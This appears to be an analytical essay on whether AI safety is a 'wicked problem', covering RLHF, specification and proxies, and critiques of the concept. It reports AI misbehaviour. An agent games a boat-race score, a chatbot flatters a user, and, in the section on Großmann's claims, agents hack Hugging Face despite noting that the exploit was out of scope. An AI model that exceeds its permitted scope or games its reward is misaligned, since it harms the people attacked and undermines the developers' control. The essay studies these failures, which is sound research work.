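# Is AI safety a wicked problem, and can its solution be specified?

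## What AI alignment and wicked problems are

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions or values. AI safety is the wider attempt to keep such systems from doing serious harm. People in both fields often speak of "solving" the problem, which implies that someone can state it, work on it, and recognise when the work is complete.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Finding checkmate in five moves is a tame problem, because the chess player knows what would count as a solution. Poverty is a wicked one. People disagree about what it consists in, and nobody expects the work of solving it ever to be finished. Writers on AI disagree about which word fits AI safety, and different words may fit different parts of it.

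Whether AI safety is a wicked problem matters because wicked problems can be managed but not solved. If AI safety is tame, it makes sense to look for a finished method and a test that shows the method has worked, and a developer whose system passed the test could fairly claim to be done. If it is wicked, there will be no such test, and more of the effort should go into monitoring, keeping decisions reversible, and institutions that can revise them.

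Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment will never be completed. Alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values, which Großmann doubts exists. Großmann also argues that concrete notions of alignment turn out to be unsolvable, and that solving those that look solvable would not necessarily prevent the harm. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an opposing view called the "simple thesis", which holds that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel doubts this thesis, but it clearly describes what a tame core of the problem would look like.

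### Three problems under two names

Part of the difficulty is that "alignment" means several things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what should be aligned and with what. They find three common pairs of answers. Some researchers mean that a system reliably carries out the tasks that its users or developers set. Others mean that a system does not create or worsen bad social trends in the setting where people use it. The researchers who first used the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016, meant that very capable future systems should not steer the world towards outcomes people do not want and put themselves beyond human control.

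The term "AI safety" is at least as broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to failures and misuse.

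For the question of wickedness a different cut is more useful. Three problems go by these names.

*Target choice* is the problem of deciding what an AI system should be aligned with, and who decides. The target might be a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if they were better informed and reasoned well, their interests, or moral values. Gabriel shows that these can differ. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. A user may also intend something that is bad for them, or try to use the system to harm someone else. In those cases, a system that serves the user's intentions will behave differently from one that serves people's interests. Choosing a target also requires deciding whose intentions or interests count when people disagree.

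*Technical alignment* is the problem of making a system reliably pursue a target that someone has given it. Gabriel's example is an artificial agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, by maximising its score. The agent found that it could score highly by driving in circles for ever, and it never finished the race. The designers wanted the boat to finish, and nobody disagreed about that target.

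*Societal safety* is the problem of keeping outcomes acceptable when many AI systems act among people and institutions. It can go wrong even if every system does what its operator wants. Jha and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what a website shows each visitor next. Such a system may maximise clicks exactly as its designers wished and still damage social cohesion or the truthfulness of what people read. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) makes the general point that fidelity to an operator's intent does not guarantee alignment with public values. Großmann expects much of the future harm to come from interactions and feedback loops in mixed societies of humans and machines. The Singapore document has moved somewhat towards this view. Its 2026 edition was the first to make societal resilience a separate area of research, because growing numbers of malfunctions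 and misuse incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

A single recommender system can raise all three problems. Its owners have to decide whether it should aim for clicks, viewers' considered satisfaction or something broader. Engineers then have to make the program pursue that goal rather than a similar measure that is easier to increase. And if every large site runs such a program, someone has to ask how public debate will be affected. Writers on alignment usually distinguish only between choosing values and getting a system to follow them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) makes this distinction and adds that research has concentrated on the technical side, somewhat neglecting the choice of values.

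### How a language model learns from human preferences

An example of a training method makes the terms "target", "proxy" and "specification" easier to follow. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A language model is first trained to predict text, and without further training it simply continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large model at this stage the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling statute and the rights of plant breeders. A model that has been through RLHF and related training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

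Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. This method is limited because tone, politeness and harmlessness do not have one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developers next show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which the question is who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the longer answer.

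From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

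The last step is optimisation. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and τ sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the language model may drift into odd regions where the scores are high and the answers are poor.

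The target is whatever the developers hoped to get, such as an assistant that is honest and useful to the people who consult it. That target doesn't appear in the formula. The algorithm raises the reward model's score, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the target. Lambert notes that this assumes the judgments of paid labellers in a controlled setting mirror what users will want later. When optimisation goes too far, the score keeps rising, but the model's performance on the target improves at first and then gets worse. Early chat models became wordy, apologetic and inclined to flatter. In April 2025, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o congratulated a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Lambert thinks that RLHF can never fully escape over-optimisation, because its reward is itself learned from data.

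A specification is an explicit statement of the target. The reward function in the boat game was a bad specification. For language models, the more familiar kind is a written document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, or the constitution that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. These documents let outsiders compare a model's behavior with what its makers intended, although Lambert cautions that outsiders do not know how much effort a company puts into making its models follow them.

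RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the answer, developers also train models directly on whether the answer passes the check, which requires no model of human preference. When developers do use preferences, they seldom run the procedure only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

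### The planning failures behind the 1973 paper

Rittel taught the science of design and Webber city planning, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper grew out of a talk in Boston in December 1969, and it starts with a puzzle about their own professions. Americans were attacking planners, educators, highway engineers and public health officials in the courts, in the streets and in political campaigns. They objected to urban renewal schemes, freeway routes and the conduct of welfare agencies. Yet these professions had paved the streets, piped in clean water, built the sewers and nearly eliminated the dreaded diseases.

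Rittel and Webber argue that the earlier problems had been the easy ones, because nearly everybody agreed on what was wrong. Once people agree that a city needs sewers, a trained engineer can work out how to build them cheaply. By the 1960s the public was asking who gained and who lost from each project, which a measure of efficiency does not show. Planners had also come to see society as a network in which fixing one problem may cause a worse one elsewhere.

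The government responded by looking for clearer goals. President Eisenhower's commission published *Goals for Americans* in 1960. Federal agencies tried a budgeting system that required them to specify the outcomes they wanted, and others built sets of social indicators, which Rittel and Webber describe as surrogates for statements of desired conditions, or proxies in machine learning terms. Neither the budgeting system nor the indicators worked well outside a few agencies, because finding the goals proved as hard as reaching them.

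They argue that the planning professions had copied the methods of science and engineering, which suit a different sort of problem. Solving an equation or working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound is a tame problem, because the task is clear beforehand and it is clear afterwards whether anyone has accomplished it. Almost all public policy questions, even how to adjust a tax rate, lack both features. Society never solves these problems, they write, but at best re-solves them, "over and over again". They use "wicked" in a sense close to "malignant", or "tricky" like a leprechaun, rather than to mean evil. But they do consider it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame.

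### Why stating a wicked problem commits one to a solution

The paper lists ten properties of wicked problems. The first is that they have no definitive formulation, which would be a statement containing everything a competent person needs to understand and solve the problem. A chess problem does have one, consisting of the position on the board, the rules, and whose move it is.

Rittel and Webber use poverty to show why a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty partly means low income, but then the formulation has to include what causes low income. The national or regional economy may be weak. Workers may lack skills, in which case the formulation must cover the education system and include where in that system the fault lies. Or the cause may be poor physical and mental health, and then the inquiry has to include the health services. Rittel and Webber also list cultural deprivation,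 where people live, problems of identity, and a lack of political and social skills, and the list could go on.

Each of these diagnoses implies a remedy. Someone who counts poor mental health services as part of the problem has proposed to improve them. If the services are poor because there are too few community centres, the proposal is to provide more. If the centres exist but staff treat people badly, the proposal is to train the staff. There is no stage at which poverty is described neutrally before someone chooses what to do about it.

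A complete statement of a problem would have to include every fact a solver might need. Which facts those are depends on the remedy the solver has in mind. Someone considering job creation will ask about factory closures, while someone considering clinics will ask about rates of illness. The writer of a complete statement would therefore need a list of every conceivable remedy in advance, and nobody has such a list. So understanding the problem and working out a response have to happen together.

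This directly challenges how systems engineers worked in the military and space programmes, where a project moved through phases: understand the mission, gather information, analyse it, work out the solution. Rittel and Webber accept that the later phases can be rigorous. In an optimisation model, a computer can search for the best plan once somebody has specified which plans are allowed, what the constraints are and how to measure performance. But they argue that specifying those things is the wicked part, and that someone has already made the most important decisions by the time the mathematics starts. They recommend replacing the phases with argument among the participants, through which an understanding of the problem and of the solution gradually emerge together.

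Rittel and Webber write at one point that finding the problem is "the same thing as finding the solution", but their poverty example does not support a claim that strong. A government may be quite sure that a region is poor because its mines closed and still have no idea what to do about it. Elsewhere they claim only that a statement of the problem specifies the direction in which one looks for a treatment, and the example does support this. Even this weaker claim makes it hard to settle the statement first and argue about remedies later, because people who favour different remedies have a reason to contest the statement.

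### The other nine properties

The remaining properties, in Rittel and Webber's numbering, are these.

2. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, that is, no criterion that tells the solver when the problem is solved. A planner could always do better, and stops when time, money or patience runs out.
3. Solutions are good or bad, and never simply true or false. Many parties are entitled to judge them, none has the authority to fix the standard, and their judgments follow their interests and values.
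4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. Its consequences spread over a practically unlimited time, and late ones may outweigh the early benefits.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation". A lost chess game seldom matters to anyone else, but a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily take it back.
6. Nobody can list all the potential solutions, or all the permissible moves. For street crime the candidates run from disarming the police to repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes.
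7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in many ways and still differ in its commuters' habits, and that one difference may outweigh all the similarities.
8. Every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Logic does not fix the level at which to attack it, and success at a low level can make things worse higher up, as when computers make an office cheaper to run and its outdated structure harder to change.
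9. People can explain the problem in numerous ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. If a city hires more police and crime still rises, a defender of the policy can always reply that it would otherwise have risen further.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis later fails, whereas planners are liable for what their decisions do to other people.

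Rittel and Webber offer these as "at least ten" distinguishing properties. They do not rank them or say whether a problem that has six of them is wicked. Because the ten are claims of different sorts, anyone applying the concept elsewhere has to decide how much each one matters.

Several properties of wicked problems are limits on what a planner can know: nobody can write a complete statement of the problem, list all the possible remedies or be sure that an earlier case is a good guide. Others concern consequences, which are long-lasting, hard to trace and often irreversible. The claim that solutions are only good or bad is about values, and the last part of the paper defends it separately. Different groups hold different values, so what solves a problem for one group creates a problem for another. Rittel and Webber know of no theory that identifies the best state of a society or determines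 which group should have its way. In their view, handing the decision to experts does not help, because an expert is one more player in a political game. A few of the properties are only partly about knowledge. For example, people choose among rival explanations partly because the evidence does not decide between them and partly because one explanation suits their intentions.

These kinds of difficulty can occur separately. A surgeon gets one attempt at a risky operation and cannot undo it, but surgeon and patient agree on what success would be. Two neighbours may know everything about a proposed car park, and be able to have it removed next year, and still want different things. Research can reduce ignorance and a pilot scheme can make a mistake less harmful, but neither can settle whose aims to serve when people's values conflict.

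## The claim that AI safety is wicked, made precise

Several writers have said that AI presents a wicked problem, but they were referring to different parts of AI. In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) applies the concept to what governments, companies and researchers should do as AI improves, and believes he is the first to do so. He ranks the problems in three classes. The highest is strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a general-purpose system that can improve itself. The second is policy problems raised by narrower systems, such as the mass automation of jobs and the military use of AI. The third is "ancillary" problems, such as holding algorithms to account. He considers the ancillary problems ordinary wicked problems and calls the others "super wicked".

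The term "super wicked" comes from research on climate policy. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) wrote that Rittel and Webber's description arguably fits most policy problems, so they added four features to identify a worse kind.

- Time is running out. Americans who wanted universal health care failed in 1993 and could try again under President Obama. People who fail to cut emissions may get no second chance, because the climate keeps changing in the meantime.
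- The people who want to end the problem are also causing it. Everyone who campaigns for lower emissions also produces some.
- The central authority that the problem calls for is weak or missing. States, industries and several levels of government have to act together, and nobody can command them all.
- Policy discounts the future irrationally. Levin and colleagues compare the public and its leaders to a smoker who knows the risks and lights up anyway. A smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday has bound her later self, and they look for climate policies that would bind later governments in a similar way.

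Gruetzemacher finds all four in AGI. Most experts in a survey he cites expected AGI within a hundred years, although the timing was very uncertain. In 2018 no intergovernmental body was responsible for making it safe. Anyone who buys AI products helps fund the next ones. The systems that come before AGI should make life better, so he doubts that people would delay them for a longer-term benefit.

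He also thinks the problems are entangled. Mass unemployment might bring in a government that drops earlier agreements on AI safety, and spies might use miniature military drones to steal from AI projects or disrupt them. AGI strategy is also entangled with the question of which outcome to aim for. He considers that question intractable because any choice of a single best future for humanity is subjective.

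The four features mostly explain why people fail to act on a problem, but leave open whether anyone can state it. Climate change is the standard example of a super wicked problem, yet Levin and colleagues report that decision makers generally agreed on keeping warming below 2 °C. Poverty has no target that clear. So AGI strategy could have all four features and still have a definitive formulation. The dispute over which future to aim for would prevent such a formulation, but Gruetzemacher discusses that dispute in only one paragraph.

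The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) claims that AI safety itself is a wicked problem. It distinguishes puzzles, problems and wicked problems, and an exercise in its section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* gives an example of each. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes is a puzzle, because the school has all the information and can work through it logically. A refrigerator that does not cool its contents is a problem. Someone has to find the faulty part, but refrigerators are well understood, so people should then be able to repair it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, with many causes and possible remedies. When a university campus banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their own bottles bought more sugary drinks.

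In the *Conclusion* of the same chapter, Hendrycks warns against treating AI safety as a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all. He calls it a wicked problem that will probably need continuing effort and flexible strategies. But AI safety might need a long investigation and still turn out to be something engineers can fix. Hendrycks goes further because interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but people can be surprised by a system and still agree on what they want it to do.

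*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) allows that researchers have made progress on controlling individual systems. It applies the word "wicked" more narrowly, to managing a future process in which AI systems carry out all AI research and keep producing more capable successors. Its reasons are that the requirements of this task are hard to define completely, every attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test the safeguards before using them. A laboratory would face all three difficulties even if its staff had no conflict of values.

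*Position* (2026) is about using AI on problems that are already wicked, many of them environmental. A system built with good intentions can make such a problem worse, because the harm comes from interactions that tests of the system's own task do not cover. The wickedness comes from the setting and would be there without any AI.

### Großmann's three claims

Großmann never uses the word "wicked", but he reaches much the same conclusion as Hendrycks and argues for it at greater length. He disagrees with people who treat alignment as something to finish, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. If alignment has no stopping rule, such a halt would never end.

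Großmann first claims that alignment is not well defined. He thinks it needs a target that people fix in advance, because if a system counts as misaligned whenever it causes harm, the verdict can change in retrospect. In his example, an AI system invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, the system has done what people wanted, but if transformers later did severe damage, it would have to be called misaligned. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known when they acted.

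Fixing a target raises three difficulties. First, people disagree about what the target should be. Second, they don't know enough about what humans want or what an action will lead to. For example, a drug company might use an AI system to improve a protein interaction, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same assistance could then help someone do harm. Third, the target changes, partly because AI systems influence the people whose values it is meant to reflect. Großmann considers the proposal that people should agree on a fair process for choosing principles instead of agreeing on values. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that someone then has to define a fair process.

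The second claim is that alignment is not solvable, even assuming its target has been specified. Developers who have written down exactly what a system must never do still have to find out whether it might do it. Computer scientists have proved that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows. For sufficiently general programs, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. Monitoring the system while it runs has similar limits. Training does not avoid the problem either, because it relies on proxies and a finite number of examples.

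Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He responds to the objection that nobody needs perfection by pointing out that a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day, and that some failures may spread to other systems. This is a strong argument against blanket guarantees, but a much weaker one against the ordinary engineering practice of making failures rare and limiting the damage from each.

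His third claim is that alignment is not sufficient. A small group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs on software they do not know. If they asked an aligned assistant for help, it might explain the software's architecture, interpret some logs and adapt a piece of code. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the break-in possible. Großmann also cites an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations made up of several such models achieved business goals better than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. He notes that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they do not test his claim directly.

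Großmann links the three claims because, in his view, success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A clear target may be impossible to verify, and a verified system may still form part of a harmful whole. If he is right, there are more problems to solve than people thought, but someone might still solve them in order. Medical schools teach anatomy before surgery, even though learning anatomy does not guarantee that a student will become a good surgeon. The stronger link is what he calls "performative target shift", in which a system's actions alter the values by which people will judge it, so a later stage changes an earlier one.

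His opening example also fits his second claim better than his first. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and described it as a misalignment incident. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The note described the limit correctly, so nobody had to settle a dispute about human values to know what the developers wanted. The failure was in getting the agent to respect that limit.

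### The objection that "wicked" is too vague

Some philosophers and policy scholars think that arguing about whether a problem is wicked is a waste of time, because the word has no settled meaning. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos make two objections in *The wicked, wicked problems*. They first set these out during the Covid-19 pandemic, in the note *Wicked Problems* (2021).

One objection is that Rittel and Webber contrast social problems with a caricature of science. Natural scientists also work on problems that are hard to define, that lack clear criteria for a solution and that nobody knows how to test. Arrhenius and Roussos give the example of equilibrium climate sensitivity, a measure of how much the planet eventually warms as carbon dioxide rises. Modellers disagree about it on technical grounds, but their choices affect results of great moral and political importance. Social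 scientists have also learned a good deal since 1973. Poverty is Rittel and Webber's own example of a wicked problem, and Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce it.

The other objection is to the list of ten properties, which Arrhenius and Roussos call a hodgepodge. Some items are truisms, some apply to decisions in general, and several are ambiguous. Every social problem counts as wicked if the list is read broadly, and almost none does if it is read strictly. They conclude that "wicked" is a dramatic label without clear conditions for its use or clear consequences for research or policy.

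The way people use the term supports this. *Wicked problems* (Lönngren and van Poeck, 2020) reports that fewer than ten papers a year used the term until 2001, but more than 200 a year did by 2017. Lönngren and van Poeck read 55 papers closely and found that these papers gave the term many different meanings and did not always use it as a theoretical concept. Some critics they cite suspect that people use it to attract money and attention to a problem, or to excuse a failure to deal with one. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (Peters and Tarpey, 2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem.

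Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, would drop the concept altogether. They argue that a policy problem is difficult when the people inquiring into it are far apart in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. It becomes very difficult only when people deliberately maintain that distance, so that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners make progress by dividing the problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others. If they are right, nothing in AI safety itself makes it intractable, and the difficulty could shrink if the parties behaved differently.

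The objection about science is fair, but it gives limited support to those who deny that AI safety is wicked. If political disputes can extend to a technical quantity such as climate sensitivity, they might also extend to technical work on AI, so engineers who hope to leave the politics to others have a new reason to worry. Field experiments are a better answer to Rittel and Webber's pessimism, although they don't resolve conflicts over the aims of policy.

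The objection about vagueness defeats anyone who says "AI safety is wicked" and leaves it there. One reply is to treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Gruetzemacher reports a version by the policy scholar Brian Head, who describes wicked problems by three factors:

- complexity, meaning many subsystems that depend on one another
- uncertainty about risks and about the consequences of acting
- divergence in people's values, viewpoints and strategic aims

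A problem that scores high on all three is wicked, and others are wicked to a lesser degree. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, build a similar typology. Its two dimensions are how well people understand the problem and its possible remedies, and how far the people involved differ. Alford and Head object to "totalising", the habit of treating all such problems as one intractable mass, and use the typology to suggest which kinds of collaboration suit which problems. They also propose judging governments by whether they make progress on the most difficult problems, since nobody can meet a demand to solve them.

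Different parts of AI safety score differently on Head's three factors. The boat-racing agent scores low on all three. Making a language model reliably follow its developer's instructions is complex and uncertain, but there is no divergence over the instructions once the developer has fixed them. Deciding which political opinions a chatbot may express involves a great deal of divergence and much less technical complexity. A contest between states that are all putting AI into their armed forces scores high on all three.

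Scoring AI safety on the three scales is more informative than giving it a single label, but it doesn't settle whether a solution can be specified, because no score marks the point at which a problem stops having a definitive formulation. Answering that question requires arguing directly about whether AI safety lacks a definitive formulation. This is the right property to examine because several other properties of wicked problems depend on it. If nobody can state what the problem is, nobody can state what would count as solving it, so there can be no stopping rule and no conclusive test.

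### Hard, complex and poorly understood problems

A very hard problem can still be clearly formulated. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove, although its statement fits on one line and everyone knew what a proof would have to show. Großmann's results about verification also concern a clearly formulated problem, because a mathematician can't prove that a question is undecidable without first saying exactly which systems and which property it is about. So even if those results apply to every AI system anyone will ever build, they would make alignment unsolvable without making it wicked. When a problem is clear but unsolvable, engineers can still look for a restricted version that they can solve, and everyone can see what they gave up. With a wicked problem, people would also disagree about whether the restricted version was the right one.

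A complex problem can still have a clear and widely accepted target. The systems theorist Russell Ackoff, whom Gruetzemacher discusses, used the word "mess" for a system of problems in which solving the parts one by one often fails to solve the whole and can seem to make it worse. A national electricity grid is an example. A repair in one place can overload a line somewhere else, and blackouts spread in ways that are hard to predict. Yet the people who run the grid and the people who depend on it largely agree that it should supply power reliably. The case in Hendrycks's textbook for calling AI safety wicked rests mostly on complexity.

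It is harder to tell a wicked problem from one that people do not yet understand, because a young science also lacks good formulations. In the early nineteenth century, some doctors blamed cholera on foul air and others on contagion. The first explanation implied cleaning the air and the second implied quarantine, and the two camps could not agree on how to state the problem. An observer with Rittel and Webber's list might have called cholera wicked. The dispute ended after researchers traced the disease to contaminated water and a bacterium.

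AI safety might be in a similar state. In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who was advising people on careers in AI policy, wrote that the field needed "disentanglement research", work that would separate its tangled questions into ones that more people could study. Gruetzemacher reports that Flynn advised most newcomers to build up their skills and wait until this bottleneck cleared. That advice is sensible for a young field, but someone facing a wicked problem would wait forever. Gruetzemacher agreed that the questions were entangled but thought it risky to keep people out, since those who went ahead anyway would lack guidance and proper review. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) denies that AI's hard problems are wicked once they are stated precisely and realistically.

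One way to tell the two apart is to ask what people would still disagree about if they had all the relevant facts. Newman and Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, looked at three policy problems in which scientific knowledge is central and concluded that the wicked tendencies persist however much scientific information people have. Having all the facts would have ended the cholera dispute, and it would end a dispute over whether the racing boat should finish the race. But if the owners of a recommender system knew exactly how each version would affect viewers' moods, friendships and politics, they would still have to decide how much of one to give up for another, and viewers might disagree with their decision.

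Nobody can run the test on AI safety today, because researchers do not know how very capable systems will behave, and some disagreements that seem to be about values may turn out to be about predictions. Two people who disagree about whether to slow AI development may want the same future and differ only about how dangerous the technology is. Experts now describe the problem in incompatible ways, but this is weak evidence that it is wicked, since experts in a young field would do so anyway.

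### The argument in four premises

Listing AI safety's difficulties is not enough to show that it has no definitive formulation. The best argument from these writers' work is as follows.

1. No specification captures the target. Whatever reward function, set of rules or written document developers produce, in some situations following it will depart from what they were aiming at.
2. People disagree about the target in ways that no neutral procedure removes.
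3. Deploying AI systems changes the target, and changes the problem too.
4. These three difficulties are so closely coupled that nobody can settle any one of them first.

Therefore, AI safety has no definitive formulation.

The premise about specification matters mainly for technical alignment, because engineers need a target in some form before they can build a system that pursues it. It also affects target choice, because people choosing between targets need to be able to say what the options are. The premise is plainly false for some narrow tasks. Even where it is true, developers may be able to work around it. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to define it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is an attempt to teach a model something that nobody has managed to write down. To support the argument, the premise has to cover targets that a system learns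 from examples as well as targets that people put into words.

Disagreement affects the choice of target and, through that choice, societal safety. A procedure for choosing a target is neutral, in the sense the premise needs, if people on every side could accept it without first giving up their position. Many procedures, such as a majority vote, produce an answer, but people dispute whether any of them is neutral. The premise barely applies to technical alignment, because engineers can make a system follow a target that half the population dislikes.

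The premise about deployment mainly concerns societal safety and has two parts. First, AI systems may change what people value, which changes the target and so affects target choice. Großmann suggests, for example, that daily contact with AI systems could make people more willing to accept machines that act on their own. Second, AI systems may change the circumstances in which people pursue the values they already have, which creates new work for institutions. For example, a public body that invites comments on its plans can read them all only because comments take time to write, and AI removes that limit. Neither kind of change need affect an engineer whose target is fixed and narrow.

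The argument then depends on coupling, the degree to which solving one subproblem changes another. Without coupling, the other premises describe three difficult problems that people could work on in turn. They could choose a provisional target by some tolerable procedure, specify it as well as they can, deploy the system, and revise the target when circumstances change. If the coupling premise is true, no such order works. What people want from AI depends on what it can do and how they have come to use it. Both depend on what its developers trained it to do, and the developers were trying to follow what people wanted.

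Some coupling is normal and harmless in engineering. A heavier aircraft needs larger engines, and larger engines make the aircraft heavier, but designers revise both a few times and the numbers settle. A simple model shows when this works. Suppose developers adjust a system by some amount to fit the target, and people's use of the adjusted system then moves the target by k times that amount, in the same direction. If k is one half, the corrections are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so the process settles. If k is 1, each correction requires another of the same size, and the developers never catch up. If k is greater than 1, they fall further behind each time. Human values do not lie along a line, so nobody should expect to measure k. But the model does show that the claim that AI safety is wicked requires the subproblems to influence each other strongly enough that repeated correction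 fails to settle, so evidence of *some* influence is not enough.

Someone could accept all four premises and still object that a formulation exists at a more general level. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, responds to the question of whose values to use by defining alignment through its structure. The definition draws on principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies delegation between parties whose aims or information may differ. People can use it to identify what kind of problem they have and where to look when a system fails. But it is not a definitive formulation in Rittel and Webber's sense, because a solver would still have to find out who the principals are and what they want, which are the matters in dispute.

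The conclusion also depends on what "AI safety" includes. If it means only keeping very capable systems under human control, people have far less to disagree about, because hardly anyone wants to lose control of them. The premise about disagreement is then weak, and the argument may fail. If the term also includes fair treatment of users and the health of public debate, disagreements about fairness and politics become part of the problem.

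## Whether human values can be written down as a target

The premise that human values can't be written down as a target is easiest to test where nobody disagrees, as with one person and one assistant, or a group whose members all want the same thing. If developers can't write down even one person's target, the premise holds even without disagreement between people. If they can, the difficulty comes from that disagreement, which is a separate premise.

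Even one person offers several possible targets. Gabriel distinguishes six, and a single request can separate them all. Suppose a student with a half-finished essay tells an assistant that has access to her accounts, "Get my essay in by midnight." What the assistant does depends on its target:

- *Instructions*: it uploads the half-finished draft at once.
- *Intentions*: she meant a finished essay, so it holds the draft back and tells her what is missing.
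- *Revealed preferences*: before her last three deadlines she had an assistant write the final pages, so it writes them.
- *Informed preferences*: her tutor gives two extra days to anyone who asks. She doesn't know this and would want them if she did, so it asks for them.
- *Interests*: she needs to learn to write, so it coaches her through the ending, although she would rather go to bed.
- *Values*: it refuses to write pages that she would hand in as her own, because that would be unfair to other students, even if she would benefit.

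Literal instructions are the easiest target to specify, because the instruction is already the specification, but almost nobody wants an assistant that follows instructions so literally that it uploads half an essay. Intentions are a better target, but people sometimes intend harm, and a fast system will encounter situations about which its user has no intentions.

Revealed preferences have the advantage that a program can observe behaviour, but, as Gabriel explains, many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. The student's record fits someone who hates writing, someone who panics at deadlines and someone who thinks everybody cheats. To choose between these explanations, a program must assume something about how rational she is. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to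 want less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Informed preferences correct for ignorance, but a fully informed student might still prefer to have someone else write her essay. People agree fairly widely about basic interests such as health, security and education, but acting in someone's interest can be wrong, as when that person would gain from a theft. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these targets, for example by letting people direct a system as they wish within limits that protect others.

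*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, provided that the reward may depend on past events as well as the present state. They may be an awkward way to express norms, but the difficulty is in finding the right function, and in what happens when developers find only part of it.

### The cost of leaving something out

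A specification that is precise but incomplete can do more damage than a vague one. Suppose a town has £12 million to divide between schools, roads, clinics and drains, and each service's value to the town is the square root of its funding in millions. The first million spent on a service adds 1 to the total value, while going from three million to four adds only 0.27. The best plan is therefore to give each service three million, for a total of 4 × √3, or about 6.93.

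Now suppose the person writing the objective forgets drains. A system that perfectly optimises the other three services gives each four million, for a total of 3 × √4, or 6.0. An official with only a vague instruction to spend the money sensibly on all four services might divide it unevenly and still achieve a higher total.

| Schools, roads, clinics, drains | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
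|---|---|---|
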